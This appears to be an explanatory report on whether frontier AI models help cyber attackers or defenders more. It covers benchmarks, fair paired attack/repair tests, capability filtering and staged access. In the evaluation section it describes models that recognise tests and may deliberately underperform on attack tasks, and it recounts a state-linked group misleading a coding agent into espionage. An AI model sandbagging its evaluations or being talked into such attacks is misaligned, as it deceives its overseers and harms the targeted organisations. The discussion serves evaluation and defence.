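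Trust may be the hardest thing in this field to repair because corrections depend on it. A reliable source may change the mind of someone who believes one false story, but a person who has stopped trusting recordings, journalists and experts has no reason to accept the correction.

AI may also be better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found in experiments that AI conversations could make people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but conversations meant to make them more confident didn't work. People who already hold a firm view have less room to become surer of it, which may explain part of the difference. An ability to weaken beliefs could help correct false information as well as spread it, since debunking a conspiracy theory also means weakening a belief.

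The evidence for the liar's dividend is limited and mixed. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments predate today's realistic AI videos, so video evidence may now be easier to dismiss. In an earlier British experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a fake video of Barack Obama left more people uncertain than deceived, and that this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Neither study followed people for years, and researchers have not established how much of any long-term decline in trust is due to AI.

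Measures against misinformation can make the problem worse. Emma Hoes and colleagues found in 2024 that common measures, including fact-checking and media literacy lessons, made people more sceptical of true statements as well as false ones. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports an intervention that helps people resist political persuasion by AI. If such interventions teach people to resist everything an AI tells them, people will also resist its corrections.

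Proving that something is real may be easier than detecting every fake. A camera can digitally sign each photo it takes, and anyone can later check whether the file has changed. As with encryption, the mathematics strongly favours the defender. But a signature can't rule out that the photographer staged the scene or photographed a screen, and it can't help verify the billions of genuine photos already taken without one. If people came to treat every unsigned photo as fake, these genuine photos would lose their value as evidence.

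## How tests of AI systems should compare harmful and protective abilities

Very few of the studies so far gave the same AI system a harmful task and the matching protective task under equal conditions. A test that does this and compares the results is called a differential capability evaluation. Developers and governments test powerful models before release, but mostly for the harm the models could do.

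### What developers and governments measure

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI's framework rates a model's dangerous abilities, and the highest rating is Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get that rating for computer security. *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's announcement, explains that the model could find an unknown flaw in a well-maintained browser and turn it into a working exploit without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI requires safeguards for models rated Critical during development as well as before release.

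Government tests also focus on harmful abilities. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tracks models' abilities in chemistry and biology, in computer security, and in working without supervision. In July 2026, it and its American counterpart tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and scores its progress towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the benchmark's 41 browser flaws. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench scores only attack, although the same flaws could be used to test whether models can repair them.

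NIST's earlier assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking came a little closer to a comparison. It reported scores of 50.5 and 40.0 on two security benchmarks and 56.2 on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix ordinary bugs in real programs. But most ordinary bugs aren't security flaws, and SWE-Bench Verified doesn't test the repaired programs against attacks, so these scores don't show whether the model is better at attack or repair.

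### Does a danger threshold need a comparison?

A developer can decide that a model is dangerous without knowing how well it protects people. A model that could help a novice start a pandemic needs safeguards no matter how good it is at designing vaccines, because a vaccine would come too late for the first victims.

The decision may also be urgent. In early August 2026, OpenAI paused work on Astra and slowed the model down because it could not rule out that Astra had critical abilities in computer security (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI did not confirm the rating until September. Testing how well Astra wrote patches would have taken time and should not have changed the decision. A company could also use a high protective score as an excuse to release a dangerous model.

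But a danger score can't show whether releasing a model would do more harm than good. Corsi and colleagues list six factors that determine whether an AI system mainly threatens or protects society, and its raw ability is only one of them. The others are who can use it, how easily they can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has and what kind of society it enters.

Withholding a model also has drawbacks that a danger score leaves out. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off worldwide. Firms and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost access to them. Whether this made anyone safer depends on how much attackers and defenders had each been gaining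 from the models.

The threshold is therefore the right way to decide whether a model needs safeguards, but deciding who should get the model, and when, requires comparing its harmful and protective abilities.

### What a fair paired test needs

A paired test can easily favour one side by accident, as several of the existing ones did. A fair test needs:

- The same targets. Both tasks should use the same flaws, unlike in EVMbench.
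- Equal information. Both sides should get the same description of the flaw, or neither should get one.
- Equal time and budget. Each side should have the same number of hours and attempts, and the same amount to spend.
- The same supporting software. In BountyBench, a change of tools was enough to reverse the result for two models, so researchers should try several sets, including some designed for attack and some for repair.
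- Live opponents. An attacking agent should face a defender who can notice it and respond, and a defending agent should face an attacker who can study its patch and try again.
- A penalty for defences that break the service. Otherwise an agent could protect a website by switching it off.

An equal budget can mean the same number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) or the same amount of money. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each attempt on a simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, that would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore pay for one full-length attempt with Claude or about 71 with DeepSeek. Researchers should report success per dollar as well as success per attempt, for both attack and defence.

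Many attack tests lack live opponents. For example, NIST reported Kimi K3's results on a simulated network that had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might have cut off the model's access early in the attack, or might never have looked at the alarms.

Grading can also be unfair to defenders. In EVMbench's detection task, an agent gets credit only for flaws that human auditors had already found. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell whether any other flaws an agent reports are real. By contrast, an attacker that steals the money by an unexpected route still succeeds.

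Refusals can make a model look less capable of attack than it is, since a model is more likely to refuse to attack than to repair. Researchers can run both tasks with safeguards on, to see what an ordinary user gets, and again with safeguards off, to see what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to recognise when they are being tested, which is harder to deal with. Such a model could deliberately do badly at attack but try its best at repair, making it look safer than it is.

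The test also has to include enough flaws to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose a model exploits 80 percent of 40 flaws and patches 70 percent of them. If the results are independent, the 95 percent margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 19 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 flaws, the margin is about 8 points. The margin is narrower still if the flaws that are hardest to exploit are also the hardest to patch.

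Other fields need different pairs of tasks. The experiments in which an AI argued for or against the same conspiracy theory are already close to a fair test of persuasion. In biology, researchers could compare how much a model helps people grow a harmless virus with how much it helps them develop a vaccine against it. But it would take much longer to confirm that the vaccine works.

### How long protection takes to arrive

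Even a perfect paired test measures only what a model can do, not when attackers or defenders will benefit. In September 2026, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

For software, testers should record how long it takes to release a patch after a flaw is confirmed, and how long it then takes for 50 and 90 percent of users to install it. The 90 percent figure is especially important because attackers can search for the machines that remain unpatched. Recording the hours staff spend checking each patch and the share of false alarms would help explain any delay. A developer can't observe all this before releasing a model, but it can use data from earlier models and from customers with early access.

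For vaccines, the equivalent measure is the time from design to first dose, and then to a billion doses. For false information, it is the share of the audience that sees a claim before the correction.

#### A release that favours attackers

The numbers in this example are invented. A model is equally good at writing exploits and patches, and takes one day for either. A thousand firms use a program, and someone announces a flaw in it on day 0. Without the model, the program's maker needs 20 days to write a patch, and attackers need 100 days to write an exploit. Once the patch is out, ten firms install it each day, so all thousand have it after 100 days.

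Evaluators can measure the danger in firm-days by adding up, across all firms, the days when a firm has no patch and attackers have a working exploit.

| Who has the model | Patch ready | Exploit ready | Exposure in firm-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 20 | Day 100 | 2,000 |
| Everyone | Day 1 | Day 1 | 50,000 |
| The maker at once, attackers 60 days later | Day 1 | Day 61 | 8,000 |
| Only the maker | Day 1 | Day 100 | 5 |

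Releasing the model to everyone makes the exposure 25 times as large, even though the model is no better at attack than at repair. Before the release, 800 firms had installed the patch by the time attackers finished the exploit. Now attackers finish it before any firm has installed the patch.

Giving the maker a head start helps, but the head start has to last 80 days to bring exposure back down to 2,000 firm-days. Faster installation also helps. If all firms installed the patch within ten days, a general release would cause 5,000 firm-days of exposure instead of 50,000.

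The example leaves out flaws that attackers know about and the maker doesn't. A model that helped the maker find those flaws could prevent more harm than late installation of fixes causes, so a general release might favour defenders of software with many such flaws.

### Can training remove one ability and keep the other?

If developers could remove a model's harmful abilities without weakening its protective ones, they could release it to everyone with much less risk. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried something like this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run privately and modify. Moonshot removed security-related material from the model's training but kept general programming tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute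 frontier of cyber capability".

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tested the effect of the cuts. An agent got a program such as the Linux kernel, its source code and a short hint about a recent flaw, and had to find a way to run any code it wanted. Within three attempts per task, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent.

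*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 percent. Without the filtering, further training would therefore have raised the score by 57.2 points, and the filtering prevented only about a sixth of that increase. Much of the ability to attack seems to come from general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

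The cut may matter even less to an attacker who can try more than one flaw. If the attacker needs to exploit only one of two flaws, and success on each is independent, the filtering lowers the overall chance of success from 99 to 96 percent.

The effect of filtering on defenders is unknown, because Moonshot's comparison covers exploits but not patches. The filtered model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still codes very well. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. But this score doesn't show that it repairs security flaws as well as the unfiltered version would, since repair also requires recognising what an attacker could do.

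If the filtering harmed repair as much as attack, defenders would lose more than attackers. Suppose the chance of patching each flaw also fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The chance of patching all ten flaws would then fall from 37 to 12 percent. Moonshot has both versions of the model, so it could test whether the filtering harms repair this much by giving both versions the same flaws to exploit and repair.

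Safeguards that judge a user's purpose instead of removing an ability have a different weakness, which is that users can lie about their purpose. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group told the agent the work was defensive security testing. Honest testers make the same requests, so a model can't always distinguish them from attackers by the conversation alone.

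OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model for finding exploitable flaws and writing fixes. OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits that a researcher sets, which should prevent accidental attacks on other people's systems. But this training doesn't ensure that the researcher is entitled to attack the systems inside those limits, so OpenAI also restricts who can use the model.

### Giving defenders access first

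Developers who restrict access to a model don't have to separate its harmful abilities from its protective ones, because they can give defenders both. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners before anyone else. In November 2026 it announced version 5.2 of one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards in computer security and biology. Organisations in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

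The case for this policy rests on the difference between the second and third rows of the example. But the defender's advantage lasts only until attackers get a similar model, which may come from someone else. AISI soon measured comparable ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*.

Open-weight models also limit the head start. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed models in attack ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Moonshot's own account of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests the lag could be shorter, since the company compares the model with closed models that had been public for at least three months.

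A lag of four to seven months would be enough for the firms in the example, but not for hospitals that need 471 days to install a patch. A head start is therefore most useful to organisations that already install updates quickly.

Attackers have begun to use open models. In early November, the NCSC's head said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Many attackers combined ready-made hacking tools with cheap open models or with closed-model access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven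 attacks*), so restricting access to closed models also works imperfectly.

These attacks used only known weaknesses, so early access to a model that was better at finding flaws would have done little for the victims, who needed to fix the flaws already found. The NCSC's finding also doesn't show how much damage AI added, because some of these attackers might have succeeded without it.

Another objection is that an AI company choosing partners for early access will favour large firms, which have security teams and existing contracts. Favouring them is partly justified, since a flaw that Microsoft fixes may protect a small clinic too. But the clinic's specialised software may come from a company that no AI developer has heard of. It would be fairer to choose partners by how many people depend on their software and how few others defend it than by their size. OpenAI has offered free scanning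 for widely used open-source projects and $10 million in credits for defensive work, which helps some organisations that would not get early access.

Moonshot argues that open-weight models also make protection more widely available, because more organisations can use them to check old software that nobody else examines. A hospital can run such a model without sending private code to another company, and no government can suddenly cut it off. These are real advantages, but nobody can withdraw an open model if it turns out to help attackers more than defenders. The hospital also benefits only if someone there has time to use the model.

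### Favouring protective technologies

In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed more broadly that governments and funders should try to delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it. A technology can reduce risk by making a dangerous technology safer, protecting people from it, or providing the same benefits in a less dangerous way. The order in which these technologies arrive matters, as with the inventions in Bostrom's urn.

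Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for something similar in a 2023 essay, *My Techno-Optimism*. He wants to speed up defensive technology in particular, partly because it can protect people without anyone having to decide who deserves power. Clean air and strong encryption fit this idea well, but early access to a powerful AI model doesn't, because one company decides who counts as a defender.

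The policy is easiest to apply where the abilities are separate. A respirator protects its wearer and is of little use for starting a pandemic, but a tool that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. AsiaOne reports, for example, that China's proposed export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering flaws. The malware ban would hardly hinder defenders, but the restrictions on discovery tools could leave foreign companies with flaws they would otherwise have fixed.

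Paired tests could help funders decide what to support. If a model exploits 90 percent of one type of flaw but repairs only 40 percent, research on repairing that type may be more useful than another general improvement in programming. If it repairs 90 percent but users install the patches a year late, the money would do more good spent on getting patches installed sooner.

#### The advantage of going first

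*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, gives a reason to think defenders can have a head start. As training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to build a model with a given ability. But the developers with the most computing power benefit from the same improvements, so they usually reach each new ability first.

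Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model able to carry out a certain attack costs $100 million to train, and that the cost of training a model with that ability halves every eight months. Two years later it would be $12.5 million, which many more groups could afford. The leading developers would have had those two years to discover the danger, warn others and build defences. They would also have much better models by then.

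Having more capable models than attackers helps only if the leading developers look for the danger and share what they find, and if a better model can stop the attack. In computer security, a better model can often find and fix the flaw before others learn of it. In biology, even a model several years ahead of the attacker's may not be able to get a vaccine to billions of people in time. The leading developers must also protect their models from theft, since a thief doesn't have to wait for training to become cheaper.

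### Publishing the scores

Paired scores could help attackers. If a table showed that a model exploits nearly all flaws of one type and repairs few of them, a criminal would know which flaws to look for and which model to use. The testing software can be dangerous too. The NCSC says that some tools now used in attacks were "originally designed for red teaming", which means testing an organisation's security by attacking it with its permission.

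OpenAI published EVMbench's tasks and testing software for other researchers to use. The tasks rely on flaws that were already public, so publishing them gives attackers few new targets, but models may have been trained on the answers.

Secret tasks would avoid both problems. A government institute could hold the tasks, publish only the overall scores for attack and repair, and share the detailed results only with the affected software makers until patches are widely installed. Outsiders would then have to trust the institute's grading, so it would help if a second institute could rerun the tests.
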